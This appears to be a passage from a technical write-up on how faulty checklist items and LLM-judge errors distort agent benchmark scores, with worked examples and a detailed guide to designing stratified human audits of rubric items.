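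Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, measured both rates by having Claude Haiku 4.5 judge short science answers against ten-item checklists. The answers were written to include or omit specific points. The judge passed 10.4% of the absent points and failed 0.1% of the present ones, which gives a factor of 0.895. With that judge, true rates of 90% and 80% would appear as about 91% and 82%, so both scores would be too high and the gap between them would shrink by only a point.

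If the error rates are known, the calculation can be reversed. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does this by subtracting the rate at which the judge passes unmet requirements from the raw score, then dividing by the factor. An observed 82% with e = 0.1 becomes (0.82 − 0.1) ÷ 0.8, or 90%. The error rates have to come from human labels, though, and labels for an ambiguous item are useful only once the labellers agree on what it means.

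Usually only some items are ambiguous. If they make up a share f of the checklist and the judge gets each one wrong with probability e, the expected gap between two systems' scores is multiplied by 1 − 2fe. This assumes that the systems differ as much on the ambiguous items as on the rest. If the judge picks yes or no at random on 5% of the items (e = 0.5), a gap of 10 points only falls to 9.5.

### Conflated and duplicated items

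Suppose an item joins three requirements with "and", and a system meets each of them in 90% of its runs. If meeting one requirement is independent of meeting the others, the system passes the item 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of the time, whereas three separate items would average 90%. If they are not independent, the item's pass rate can be anywhere from 70%, if the system never misses two requirements in the same run, to 90%, if it always misses all three together.

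Conflation also distorts comparisons between systems. If an item combines three independent requirements, systems that meet each one 90% and 80% of the time pass the item 72.9% and 51.2% of the time, so a gap of 10 points becomes nearly 22. Systems that meet each requirement 30% and 20% of the time pass the item 2.7% and 0.8% of the time, a gap of less than 2 points. Conflated items therefore exaggerate differences between strong systems and understate differences between weak ones.

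Items that bundle several requirements also reduce the weight of each one. If a checklist has nine ordinary items and one that covers three requirements, an agent that passes the nine ordinary items scores 90% whether it misses one of the three requirements or all of them. With the bundled item split into three, the checklist has twelve items, and the agent scores 91.7% if it misses one requirement and 75% if it misses all three.

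A duplicated item gives one requirement extra weight. An agent that fails one item out of ten scores 90%. If the failed item appears twice, the agent fails two out of eleven and scores 81.8%. If a passed item appears twice instead, the score rises to 90.9%.

Duplicate items can change a ranking. Suppose agent A breaks one of ten requirements and agent B breaks two others, so they should score 90% and 80%. If the item that A failed appears twice in the checklist, both score 81.8%. If it appears three times, A scores 75% and B scores 83.3%.

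A more elaborate scoring formula does not necessarily correct for faulty items. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out that a weighted sum can give the same total to different patterns of verdicts. They instead estimate the quality level that best explains the whole pattern, given each item's difficulty and how well it separates good responses from bad ones. But their model assumes that verdicts are independent once quality is known. A duplicated item breaks that assumption, so the model would count one mistake as two pieces of evidence.

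Items with correlated verdicts are not necessarily duplicates. A good agent tends to do many things well, so verdicts can correlate even when the items test different requirements. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), five criteria had an average correlation of about 0.60 across 210 attempts, yet each contributed distinct information to the decision to accept or reject the work. Deleting every correlated item would therefore remove real requirements.

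### Untriggered items

Suppose a checklist has 30 items, of which 20 apply to a run and 10 are conditional items whose triggers never occurred. The agent fails 3 of the 20. Its score depends heavily on what the benchmark does with the other 10:

| Treatment of the 10 untriggered items | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude them | 17 ÷ 20 | 85% |
| Count them as passed | 27 ÷ 30 | 90% |
| Count them as failed | 17 ÷ 30 | 56.7% |

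Excluding items whose trigger never occurred makes the score the share of applicable rules that the agent followed, which is normally what it is supposed to mean. Counting these items as passed rewards inactivity, and counting them as failed penalizes the agent for situations that never arose. If a trigger is loosely worded, the same item can be excluded, passed or failed on the same run.

One drawback of exclusion is that each remaining item counts for more. A single failure lowers the score by 5 percentage points when there are 20 items, but by only 3.3 when there are 30. Exclusion also leaves room for the avoidance that Ding and colleagues warn about. If all three of the agent's failures were on conditional items, an otherwise identical agent that never triggered those items would score 17 out of 17.

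Several benchmarks do more than simply exclude criteria that do not apply. In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests agents on financial spreadsheets, 36 of the 129 criteria are conditional. When one does not apply, the benchmark redistributes its weight among the other criteria in its category, so excluding a formatting criterion does not increase the weight of accuracy. *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark for software documentation, excludes conditional criteria that do not apply and also has "guardrails" that deduct a point if violated but earn nothing otherwise, so an agent gains no credit just for avoiding an optional risk.

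*GDP.xlsx* (2026), a benchmark on professional workbooks, has 791 criteria, of which 124 are conditional. Many of these apply only to entries that the response includes, so omitting an entry avoids the check. Every rubric therefore also has at least one criterion that requires content, so an empty response cannot pass a task.

Untriggered items also need to be kept separate from items the judge cannot assess and from answers the system never gave. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for rubric scoring, offers four ways to handle a criterion the judge cannot assess: skip it, score it zero, give partial credit or count it as failed. Skipping, the default, is reasonable if the record is incomplete through no fault of the system, but it rewards the omission if the system itself left out the evidence.

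In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) corrected errors in several benchmarks and rescored the same model responses. They found that exclusion changed the results on ConditionalQA, a question-answering benchmark whose official scorer drops questions for which a model returned no usable prediction. Of 285 questions, Gemma 4 31B had no usable prediction for 53 and GPT6 Luna for 24, mainly because of invalid output format. Gemma scored 58.0% and Luna 52.3% with these questions dropped, but 47.2% and 47.9% with them counted as zero, which reversed their order. Haiku 5.5 had none missing and scored 58.6% either way, so its lead over Gemma grew from less than a point to more than 11.

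### The all-items-passed rate

A faulty item can lower a run's average score by no more than that item's share of the checklist, but it can make the run fail the whole task under the all-items-passed rate.

Because a run has to meet every requirement, conflating or duplicating items doesn't change its score if the judge is consistent. Excluding untriggered items gives the same result as passing them. The harmful items are those that fail runs that broke no rule, such as over-specified items or items the judge misreads.

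If every task has n items and each item is independently faulty with probability f, the probability that a task has no faulty items is (1 − f)ⁿ. With OctoBench's average of 32.7 items per task and f = 5%, this is about 19%. The 5% is an assumption, but it is close to the upper limit that Ding and colleagues report from their human audit.

A faulty item fails a compliant run with some probability s. If a fraction f of items are faulty and a task has n items, an agent that obeys every instruction passes the whole task with probability (1 − fs)ⁿ, which is the ceiling on the all-items-passed rate. With s = 0.5, f = 5% and n = 32.7, the ceiling is 0.975^32.7, or about 44%, and that agent's average score is 1 − fs, or 97.5%.

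| Faulty items | Tasks with no faulty item | Ceiling on the all-items-passed rate | Perfect agent's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 72% | 85% | 99.5% |
| 2% | 52% | 72% | 99.0% |
| 5% | 19% | 44% | 97.5% |
| 10% | 3% | 19% | 95.0% |

All rows assume 32.7 items per task and s = 0.5. The ceiling would be higher if many items did not apply. For example, with 25 applicable items, 5% of them faulty, the ceiling would be 53%.

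If the faults affect all systems alike, a system's observed rate is its true rate multiplied by the ceiling. With a ceiling of 44%, Claude Opus 4.5's 28% on OctoBench would correspond to a true rate of about 64%. This is only an illustration, because the value of s is invented and some faulty items pass runs that they should fail, which raises the observed rate. Still, a small share of faulty items could account for a good part of the gap between OctoBench's two metrics.

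The ceiling depends heavily on the independence assumption. With 5% faulty items, OctoBench's 217 tasks would contain about 355 of them. If these came in groups of four, with each group in a single checklist, they would affect only 89 tasks and leave 59% of tasks clean. The ceiling would then rise to 62% if each faulty item failed compliant runs independently, or to about 80% if the four failed together, as they might when they all require parts of the same unnecessary method. If the faulty items were instead spread evenly, every task would have one or two, and the ceiling would fall to about 34%.

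The perfect agent's average score is 97.5% in all of these cases, because it depends only on how many verdicts are wrong, not on which tasks they fall in. (This assumes checklists of equal length.)

Pollanen (2026), in *The Price of Correlated Tests*, derives a similar result for companies that release a model only if it passes every test in a suite. If each of 20 tests wrongly fails a good model 5% of the time, 35.8% of good models pass all 20 when the errors are independent, and 55.5% pass when the underlying scores have a correlation of 0.3. Either way, the share that passes falls towards zero as the suite grows, so longer checklists need items with lower error rates.

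Real errors appear to cluster. In Zhu's experiment, 5 of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested a similar assumption on panels that took a majority vote among repeated verdicts from one judge model. Predictions that treated the errors as independent differed from the panels' actual accuracy by a median of 8 to 9 percentage points. Allowing for correlation reduced the difference to less than one percentage point.

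OctoBench's item verdicts are also far from independent. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 85.64% of items on average, and tasks have an average of 32.7 items. If the verdicts were independent, it would have passed every item on fewer than 1% of tasks, but it did so on 28%. Its failures must therefore be concentrated in some tasks. Most of them may be the agent's own mistakes, though, so the concentration doesn't show how the faulty items are distributed.

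The all-items-passed rate is still a reasonable metric despite these problems. *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark for knowledge work, makes a good argument for strictness: a financial model with the wrong discount rate is harmful however well it is written, and partial credit would obscure that. It therefore applies the strict rule only to mandatory criteria. A response that fails any of these scores zero, while optional criteria add to the score of a response that passes all the mandatory ones. With six mandatory items instead of 32.7, the ceiling in the 5% example would be 86%. Marking items as mandatory also shows designers which ones to check most carefully.

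How doubtful verdicts are treated also matters more under strict scoring. In *ShellBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday computer tasks, a run does not pass if the judge finds any criterion ambiguous, even if none failed. This avoids giving credit without evidence, but it means an ambiguous item prevents a pass just as a failed one does.

### Errors that change the ranking

If the judge is better than chance and its sensitivity and specificity are the same for every system, judging errors shift the average scores and shrink the gaps between them but don't change their expected order. The observed order can still differ from the expected one if the remaining gaps are small.

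Xiao and Cai found an extreme example in a tax task from LegalBench, a collection of legal benchmarks. The scorer deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as 25,948,713. It accepted only 8 or 9 of 96 answers from each of three models. Luna led by one answer, but that lead meant almost nothing because the scorer had rejected most of each model's correct answers. After Xiao and Cai fixed the decimal error and a smaller fault in handling zeros, Haiku had 91 correct, Gemma 88 and Luna 87.

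Errors are more serious when they affect one system more than another. Schultzberg gives an example in which a new version of a system improves from 63% to 65%. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 on the old version, so the 2-point gain should appear as 1.7 points. But if the judge is 3 percentage points less sensitive to the new version's outputs, the new version's measured score drops by 0.03 × 65 = 1.95 points. The improvement then appears as a decline of 0.25 points, and testing on more tasks makes this estimate more precise without correcting it.

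Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much larger reversal with real models on biology questions that had known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. A correction that assumed the judge had the same error rates for both models increased Gemma's deficit to 33 points. Estimating the correction separately for each model, with a method that relies more on human labels when the judge is poor, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead.

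A faulty item can distort scores even when the judge is perfectly accurate. Suppose two agents follow every instruction in a task, but one of the ten checklist items checks for a habit of the reference agent that the task does not require. If one agent shares the habit in 90% of its runs and the other in 20%, they pass an average of 99% and 92% of the items, a gap of 7 points. The gap grows to 70 points if the score is the share of runs that pass every item, because the agents then score 90% and 20%.

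An ambiguous item can have the same effect if the judge always reads it the same way. A judge who applies "leaves the JSON export unchanged" to the export code rather than its output will fail every agent that moves a function, and only those agents. The model with constant e does not describe this case, because the error depends on how each agent works.

Errors in a benchmark can misrepresent the gap between models even when the ranking is unaffected. In RuleArena Tax, another benchmark that Xiao and Cai examined, the reference program had skipped an instruction to replace negative amounts with zero. Correcting it changed 27 of the 300 reference answers. Haiku's lead over Gemma fell from 14 cases to 4, but the order of the models stayed the same.

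### What has to be measured

Calculating how faulty items change scores requires data on the fault rate, how often a faulty item fails a compliant run, whether the faults fall in the same tasks, and whether they affect some systems more than others. The examples above show that a 5% fault rate is compatible with ceilings of both 34% and 80%.

OctoBench's faults cluster in items about tool definitions and skill documents, but this is only partly enough to estimate their effect on scores. Skill documents appear in 48 of the 217 tasks, so faults in items about them would be limited to those tasks. Tool definitions appear in 197 tasks, so faults in items about them could be spread across nearly the whole benchmark. To estimate the effect on scores, an audit would also need to record which task each faulty item came from and which kinds of compliant run it would fail.

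## How to design a stratified human audit

A human audit can supply most of these figures. Annotators check a sample of items against the validity criteria, and researchers use the results to estimate the share of faulty items in the whole benchmark. In a stratified audit, researchers sort the items into groups, or strata, sample each stratum separately, and weight the results by stratum size.

An overall fault rate can hide a bad stratum unless the audit also reports a rate for each stratum. Suppose a benchmark has 2,000 items about tools and skills, of which 12% are faulty, and 5,000 other items, of which 2% are faulty. That makes 240 + 100 = 340 faulty items out of 7,000, or 4.9%, so the researchers could truthfully report that over 95% of their items are valid. But scores for tools and skills would deserve much less trust than the overall score, because 12% of the items in that category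 are faulty.

### Choosing the strata

Researchers must assign each item to exactly one stratum before anyone checks it. Ding and colleagues sampled OctoBench's items by instruction source, check type, and whether the item was conditional. Seven sources, six types, and the conditional split give 84 possible combinations, so a sample of 300 would average fewer than four items per combination.

Using a few strata whose fault rates probably differ is more practical. OctoBench's known faults cluster in items about tools and skills, and loose triggers affect only conditional items. A new audit could therefore use four strata, dividing items by whether they are about tools and skills and by whether they are conditional.

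OctoBench does not label its items as conditional or unconditional, so auditors would have to do that first, perhaps by searching the descriptions for "if" and "when" and reviewing the results. Labeling mistakes make the strata less informative but do not bias the overall estimate, because each item keeps the weight of the stratum it came from.

Strata can also be based on how much the judges agree. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark on how agents act under risk, sampled 251 cases for human review according to whether its panel of judge models was unanimous, had a majority or was split. This ensured that annotators saw enough difficult cases. A checklist audit could likewise oversample items on which the judges often disagree, but the sample's raw fault rate would then probably overstate the rate for the whole checklist unless the researchers weighted the results.

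### Fixing the sample in advance

Fixing the sample before annotation starts keeps researchers from skipping items that take a long time to check, or stopping when the results look good. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu et al., 2026) did this in its audit of a dataset of 959 multiple-choice questions, each with passages that support either the right answer or one specific wrong answer. The same procedure works for checklist items.

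They first froze the dataset. Within each of five strata, they then ranked the questions by their hashes under a fixed seed and selected the top 15, 35 or 50. A hash function turns any text into a number that looks random but is the same every time, so anyone with the questions, the seed and the code can reproduce the sample and confirm that nobody swapped a question. The selection did not use the models' answers. Separate hashes determined who reviewed each question and in what order.

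The audit found one faulty question, which Wang and colleagues left in the release. Repairing items during an audit is confusing because the estimated fault rate then describes a version that no longer exists. Repairing them afterwards is fine, but it hardly changes the overall fault rate. If annotators found 15 faulty items in a sample of 300 from OctoBench and the researchers fixed them all, about 5% of the other 6,798 items would still be faulty.

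Dropping difficult items after sampling can also distort the result. *AURA-Eval* kept 243 of its 251 cases after a quality review, and removed four scenarios because the user's request was too ambiguous to label. Removing ambiguous cases is sensible in a study of how well judges perform. In an audit of item validity, items that annotators cannot decide must be counted, because undecidability is one of the faults the audit is meant to detect.

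### What the annotators see

Annotators need the item, the agent's instructions from every source, the record the judge will receive and the rest of the checklist. Ding and colleagues gave their annotators the task specification, project files, tool definitions and excerpts from trajectories. Excerpts save time, but a searchable copy of the whole record is safer because whoever selects the excerpts decides what evidence the annotators see.

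Annotators should read the instructions and decide whether they contain the requirement before opening any run. Otherwise, they may mistake a reference agent's habit for a natural requirement because they have just watched the agent follow it.

Annotators need the rest of the checklist to find duplicates. In a random sample of 300 from 7,098 items, the chance that a given item's duplicate is also in the sample is about 4%, so annotators who saw only the sampled items would miss almost every duplicate. A pair of duplicates contains only one unnecessary item, so the audit also needs a rule for counting them. One option is to count an item as a duplicate only if the matching item appears earlier in the checklist.

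Each criterion should have its own question. Ding and colleagues combined "unambiguous and binary-decidable" in one judgement, which has the same drawback as a conflated checklist item. A form for a new audit might look like this:

| Question | What the annotator records |
|---|---|
| Would competent readers understand the item in the same way? | Two conflicting readings, if the answer is no |
| Does the evidence settle it as yes or no, without a judgement of degree? | The word or threshold that causes the problem |
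| Do the instructions state or clearly imply the requirement? | The words that justify it |
| Does the judge have what it needs to check the item? | The message, tool result or reference value |
| Is the item free of overlap and conflict with the others? | The identifier of the other item |
| If the item is conditional, does the record settle whether it applies? | The event that triggers it |

For every faulty item, the annotator should also note the task and describe a compliant run that would fail the item, if there is one. Auditors can use these notes to estimate how faulty items affect scores.

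All the questions have yes-or-no answers, and "yes" always means that the item is sound. Raters can agree poorly when they use a scale. In *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), two raters used a 1-to-5 scale to score exam questions written by language models on ambiguity, correctness of the answer key, solvability and format. Their agreement was about the same as chance for the answer key and worse than chance for the other three. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to raters using the scale differently and to most scores being near the top. Agreement on ambiguity was so far below chance that the raters may have read the scale in opposite directions, with 5 meaning "very clear" to one and "very ambiguous" to the other.

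Wang and colleagues told annotators to answer "yes" only if a question met the whole criterion. Every "no" required a note and a label of "clear issue" or "unsure". The "unsure" label is useful because without it, annotators would have to record doubtful cases as "yes" or "clear issue".

### Two annotators and an adjudicator

Two people should review each item independently, and neither should have helped to write it. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had people judge whether agents had met rubric items, and told them not to consult each other's labels or any model's prediction. Wang and colleagues divided 150 questions among six annotators so that each person reviewed 50 and every pair shared 10. This keeps the result from depending on one unusually strict or lenient pair.

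A third person then settles the disagreements. In *ComboShoppingBench* (2026), a benchmark for shopping agents, an expert reviewed 65 flagged decisions, including every one on which the two annotators disagreed. Giving the adjudicator a random sample of items that both annotators passed also helps, because two people can overlook the same fault. Researchers should calculate agreement from the original labels, since adjudication removes the disagreements.

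This work is expensive. In the rubric study above, labeling the full benchmark twice and resolving the differences took about 500 person-hours, or roughly $24,500 at $49 an hour.

### The weighted estimate

Let N be the number of items in the benchmark and N_h the number in stratum h. The annotators check n_h items from that stratum, and a share p_h of them are faulty. The estimated fault rate for the benchmark is

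p = Σ (N_h ÷ N) × p_h

where the sum runs over all strata. Course notes from the University of Arizona give the formula for its estimated variance:

V = Σ (N_h ÷ N)² × (1 − n_h ÷ N_h) × p_h(1 − p_h) ÷ (n_h − 1)

The standard error is the square root of V. The factor (1 − n_h ÷ N_h) is the finite population correction. It shrinks as the annotators check more of a stratum and reaches zero when they have checked all of it.

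In the invented benchmark, suppose annotators check 150 items from each stratum and find 18 faults among the items about tools and skills and 3 among the other items. Pooling the sample gives 21 ÷ 300 = 7%. This is too high because half the sample comes from the stratum with the higher fault rate, which contains only two-sevenths of the items. Weighting each stratum's fault rate by its share of the benchmark gives (2,000 ÷ 7,000) × 12% + (5,000 ÷ 7,000) × 2% = 4.9%.

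The standard error is about 1.1 percentage points, so an approximate 95% interval runs from 2.7% to 7.0%. Even though the estimate is below 5%, this audit would not establish that over 95% of the items are valid.

Weighting changes an estimate only if the strata have different rates and the researchers sampled them at different intensities. In *ComboShoppingBench*, it changed agreement between judges and humans by at most 0.10 percentage points. Wang and colleagues report an unweighted fault rate of 1 in 150, or 0.67%. The faulty question came from a stratum that made up 50 of the 150 sampled questions but only 192 of the 959 in the dataset, so weighting would reduce the estimate to 0.40%.

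### Dividing the sample between strata

Proportional allocation gives each stratum the same share of the sample as it has of the benchmark. OctoBench's item counts by check type, which Ding and colleagues publish, show the weakness of this approach. The table divides a sample of 300 in two ways, proportionally and with at least 30 items from each type.

| Check type | Items | Proportional sample | Sample with a minimum of 30 | Items that each sampled item represents in the second design |
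|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 5,622 | 237.6 | 120 | 46.9 |
| Implementation | 889 | 37.6 | 50 | 17.8 |
| Understanding | 303 | 12.8 | 35 | 8.7 |
| Testing | 156 | 6.6 | 35 | 4.5 |
| Modification | 89 | 3.8 | 30 | 3.0 |
| Configuration | 39 | 1.6 | 30 | 1.3 |

A proportional sample of 300 items contains fewer than two of the 39 configuration items, too few to estimate their fault rate. A simple random sample of the same size would have an 18% chance of containing none.

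The second design allows a rough estimate for every type but makes the overall estimate less precise. If 5% of the items of every type were faulty, the standard error of the overall estimate would rise from 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points. *Stratified Sampling*, a set of course notes, describes the same trade-off for equal allocation, which takes the same number of items from each stratum and suits audits that mainly compare strata.

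Neyman allocation instead minimizes the variance of the overall estimate for a fixed sample size n. As Zuev (2013) explains in lecture notes, it samples a stratum more heavily if the stratum is large or its values vary a lot:

n_h = n × N_h σ_h ÷ Σ N_j σ_j

For a yes-or-no outcome, σ_h is the square root of p_h(1 − p_h). In the invented benchmark, σ is 0.325 for the items about tools and skills and 0.14 for the others. Neyman allocation therefore samples 144 items about tools and skills and 156 others, whereas proportional allocation samples 86 and 214.

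Neyman allocation improves the overall estimate only slightly. The standard error is 1.09 percentage points, compared with 1.19 under proportional allocation and 1.22 without strata. It helps more in the worse stratum, where it reduces the standard error of the fault rate from about 3.5 points under proportional allocation to 2.6.

Neyman allocation depends on the fault rates, which the audit is meant to estimate. A small pilot can provide rough values, but if it finds no faults in a stratum, the estimated σ is zero and the formula assigns that stratum no items. Setting a minimum sample size for each stratum avoids this, as does adding one imaginary faulty item and one imaginary sound item to each stratum's pilot results.

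### Intervals for rare faults

The usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly when faults are rare. With 3 faults in 150 items, it runs from −0.2% to 4.2%, but a fault rate can't be negative. With no faults, its width is zero, as if the sample had proved every item valid.

The exact approach for zero faults is to find the highest fault rate that could plausibly have produced such a sample. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no faults in n items is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives an upper 95% bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 50 items, that is about 5.8%, so 50 flawless items do not even show that the fault rate is below 5%. It takes 299 flawless items to bring the bound below 1%. (These are one-sided bounds. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval for 50 items is 7.1%.)

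A small sample from a stratum gives only a rough estimate of that stratum's fault rate. Wang and colleagues found no faults in two strata with samples of 15, which puts an upper bound of about 18% on the fault rate in each. Zheng and colleagues had raters review up to 25 questions from each of six generators. The raters flagged two questions from each of two generators and none from three others, but even zero flagged questions out of 25 is compatible with a true rate of up to 11%.

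These calculations assume the sample is a small part of the stratum. If annotators checked 30 of OctoBench's 39 configuration items and found no faults, the upper bound would be one faulty item among the remaining nine, or 2.6% of the stratum. Checking those nine as well would remove the sampling error.

If there are a few faults, the Wilson interval is a good choice:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

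Here z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from 0.7% to 5.7% with 3 faults in 150 items, and from 7.7% to 18.2% with 18 faults. The intervals don't overlap, so the audit would show clearly that the two invented strata differ.

A stratum whose sample contains no faults also causes trouble in the weighted estimate, because it adds nothing to the estimated variance, however large the stratum is. Finding no faults in 150 of the 5,000 other items would still be consistent with about 100 faulty ones. The researchers should report that stratum's upper bound separately and not rely on the overall interval alone.

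### Items from the same task

The formulas above assume that researchers draw items individually within each stratum. This can be inefficient because annotators have to read a task's instructions and records before they can judge any of its items. A random sample of 300 OctoBench items would come from roughly 160 tasks. Annotators would have less to read if researchers chose some tasks first and then selected several items from each.

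But items from one task tend to share faults, since the same generator wrote them from the same reference runs. Checking a second item from a task therefore adds less information than checking an item from a new one. If annotators check m items per task and the faults within a task have a correlation of ρ, the variance increases by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

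Dividing the number of items by this factor gives the effective sample size. The table assumes a correlation of 0.1.

| Design | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 300 items drawn individually | 1 | 300 |
| 5 items from each of 60 tasks | 1.4 | 214 |
| 10 items from each of 30 tasks | 1.9 | 158 |
| All items from 9 tasks (about 294) | 4.2 | 71 |

Sampling five items from each of 60 tasks looks like a reasonable compromise. The effective sample size can replace n in the Wilson formula. With an observed fault rate of 5%, this widens the interval from 3.1–8.1% to 2.8–8.8%.

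Sampling tasks first also changes the weights. Each item's weight is 1 divided by its probability of selection. If researchers choose 60 of 217 tasks and then 5 of the 33 items in one of those tasks, each of the 5 items had a 4.2% probability of selection, or (60 ÷ 217) × (5 ÷ 33). Its weight is therefore about 24, which means it represents about 24 items.

When a task's checklist items fall into different strata, a bootstrap is the simplest way to get an interval for the weighted fault rate. Each repetition draws whole tasks at random from the sample, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original sample, and then recalculates the rate. After thousands of repetitions, the interval is the middle 95% of the results. *ComboShoppingBench* resampled complete cases 5,000 times, so that it never treated rubric items from the same case as independent. A bootstrap does not help if the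 sample contains no faults, because every repetition then gives zero.

The choice of which groups to resample can greatly change the uncertainty interval. Wang and colleagues found that false passages misled models more often than true passages with the wrong scope, such as a fact about the wrong year, by 46 percentage points. The interval was 42 to 50 points when they resampled 489 groups of related questions, but 30 to 57 when they resampled 132 broader groups that also joined questions with shared source documents. OctoBench's 217 tasks use only 34 software environments, and tasks in the same environment may share policy files, so an audit should also try resampling environments.

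Auditors who check only one or two items per task learn little about whether faults cluster in the same checklists, which strongly affects the all-items-passed rate. Auditors who want to correct that rate should also check every item in some checklists.

### Agreement when almost every item is sound

Two annotators who pass almost every item will agree on almost all of them, even if they never notice the same fault. Chance-corrected measures are meant to account for this, but they can produce surprising results when faults are rare.

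Besides the scales, Zheng and colleagues had their two raters mark whether each exam question had a fatal flaw. Labels from both raters were available for 146 of the 150 sampled questions. The raters agreed on 97.3% of these, but Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as kappa, was only 0.32.

The published agreement rate of 97.3% means the raters agreed on 142 of 146 questions and disagreed on four. Five questions were flagged by at least one rater, so the raters must have agreed that one of them was flawed.

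| Raters' labels | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both flagged a fatal flaw | 1 |
| Only one flagged a fatal flaw | 4 |
| Neither flagged a fatal flaw | 141 |

Alpha is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. The observed disagreement is 4 ÷ 146 = 0.0274. The expected disagreement is the chance that two labels drawn at random from all 292, without replacement, differ. Six of the labels are flags and 286 are not, so this chance is 2 × 6 × 286 ÷ (292 × 291) = 0.0404. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.0274 ÷ 0.0404 = 0.32, which matches the published value. Cohen's kappa would be 0.32 or 0.33, depending on how the four disagreements were split between the raters.

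The raters disagreed on very few questions, but random labelling with so few flags would also have produced very few disagreements. Alpha is therefore extremely sensitive to a change in any one of the 292 labels. If both raters had flagged one of the four disputed questions, alpha would have been 0.56, which is moderate agreement. If one rater had not flagged the only question they both flagged, alpha would have been −0.01, which is chance level.

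*AMLworld-Compact* (2026), a benchmark for detecting money laundering, has a more extreme case. For one step of the task, three annotators were unanimous on 27 of 28 items, yet Fleiss' kappa was −0.01. For another step, they passed every item, so kappa was undefined.

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, argued that kappa and similar measures overestimate chance agreement when a trait is very rare or very common, and proposed a different coefficient, AC1. In his model, raters guess only on some cases, and a guess is equally likely to be yes or no. If nearly all labels are the same, raters probably guessed little. He therefore sets chance agreement for two categories at 2π(1 − π), where π is the overall share of flags.

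For the exam questions, π is 6 ÷ 292 = 0.0205, which gives a chance agreement of 0.0403. AC1 is then (0.9726 − 0.0403) ÷ (1 − 0.0403) = 0.97, while alpha for the same table is 0.32.

Xie (2013) argues that AC1 is a better alternative to kappa, but AC1 has a serious weakness in an audit of rare faults because it cannot distinguish careful work from passing almost everything without checking. If two annotators ignore the items and each flags 2% of them at random, they will agree 96.1% of the time and AC1 will be 0.96, while alpha will be close to zero. Gwet's model does not cover this behaviour because it assumes that guesses are split evenly, whereas a bored or overloaded annotator may well pass almost everything.

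The choice between kappa and AC1 matters less when both labels are common. Yazdani and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.87 and an average AC1 of 0.92 for repeated verdicts from a judge model that leaned towards "present".

The low alpha in the exam-question audit means that there is little evidence that the two raters recognize the same flaws. It does not mean that they often disagreed, that most of their labels were wrong or that many questions were flawed. Of the six flags, only two were on the one question that both raters flagged, so agreement on flaws was 2 ÷ 6, or 33%. Agreement on sound questions was 282 ÷ 286, or 98.6%.

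The rule for combining two raters' flags affects the estimated fault rate. Zheng and colleagues counted a question as flawed if either rater flagged it, which gives 5 out of 146, or 3.4%. If both raters had to flag it, the rate would be 1 out of 146, or 0.7%. Adjudicating the four questions that only one rater flagged would settle which figure is closer, but only for flaws that at least one rater noticed.

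There may also be flaws that nobody noticed. Suppose two raters worked independently and each correctly flagged three flaws, only one of which they had in common. Each rater found one of the other's three, so each probably found about a third of all the flaws. That suggests nine in total, four of which both raters missed. This estimate is very rough because it relies on a single shared flaw, but it shows why a high percentage of agreement doesn't prove that an audit was thorough.

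Wang and colleagues reported only raw agreement, 149 of 150 questions, because nearly all the answers were "yes" and alpha would have been unstable. That is defensible, but publishing the full table of labels is better because readers can calculate any coefficient from it.

### What an audit should report

Ding and colleagues report that over 95% of OctoBench's audited items met all their criteria, but their description of the audit gives no sample size. The missing number matters. With 4 faults in 100 items, the Wilson interval extends to 9.8%, while with 40 faults in 1,000 it extends only to 5.4%. An audit report should include:

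- The version of the checklists, and whether the researchers repaired any items before, during or after the audit.
- The definition of each stratum, its total number of items and the number sampled.
- The method and date of selection, with the seed and code if possible.
- Who the annotators were, whether they had helped to write the items, and what instructions and records they saw.
- The exact questions, the rule for calling an item faulty and the rule for counting duplicates.
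- The number of missing, unsure and excluded labels, with reasons.
- The fault rate for each criterion and each stratum, with intervals suited to rare faults.
- The weighted overall rate, with an interval that allows for items from the same task.
- The full table of the two annotators' labels before adjudication, for each question, alongside any agreement coefficient.
- The results of adjudication, including any check of items that both annotators passed.
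- A list of the faulty items, with the task each came from and the kind of compliant run it would fail.

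## What human reviewers find in generated checklists

OctoBench's audit used much of this design, including stratified sampling and two independent annotators. Ding and colleagues asked the annotators whether each item was unambiguous and binary-decidable, whether explicit evidence supported it, and whether it was consistent with the other items and did not repeat them. Over 95% of the items met all three criteria.

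This is encouraging because the annotators judged individual items with the agent's instructions in front of them. But the result is hard to check because the paper omits the sample size, the annotators' agreement, the fault rate in each stratum and the rule for items that only one annotator faulted. In the audit of exam questions, the choice of that rule alone could change the fault rate fivefold.

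Ding and colleagues list the kinds of fault that remained. Some items were ambiguous or combined several requirements. Others required something that the evidence did not state. A smaller number required a judgement of degree or had loose triggers, and there were occasional near-duplicates. Elsewhere, however, they list loose triggers among the three main causes, and without counts it is unclear how common these were.

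The generator's prompt already specified items that a judge could answer yes or no and score independently, but specifying these properties evidently does not guarantee them.

### Explicit rules and implicit workflows

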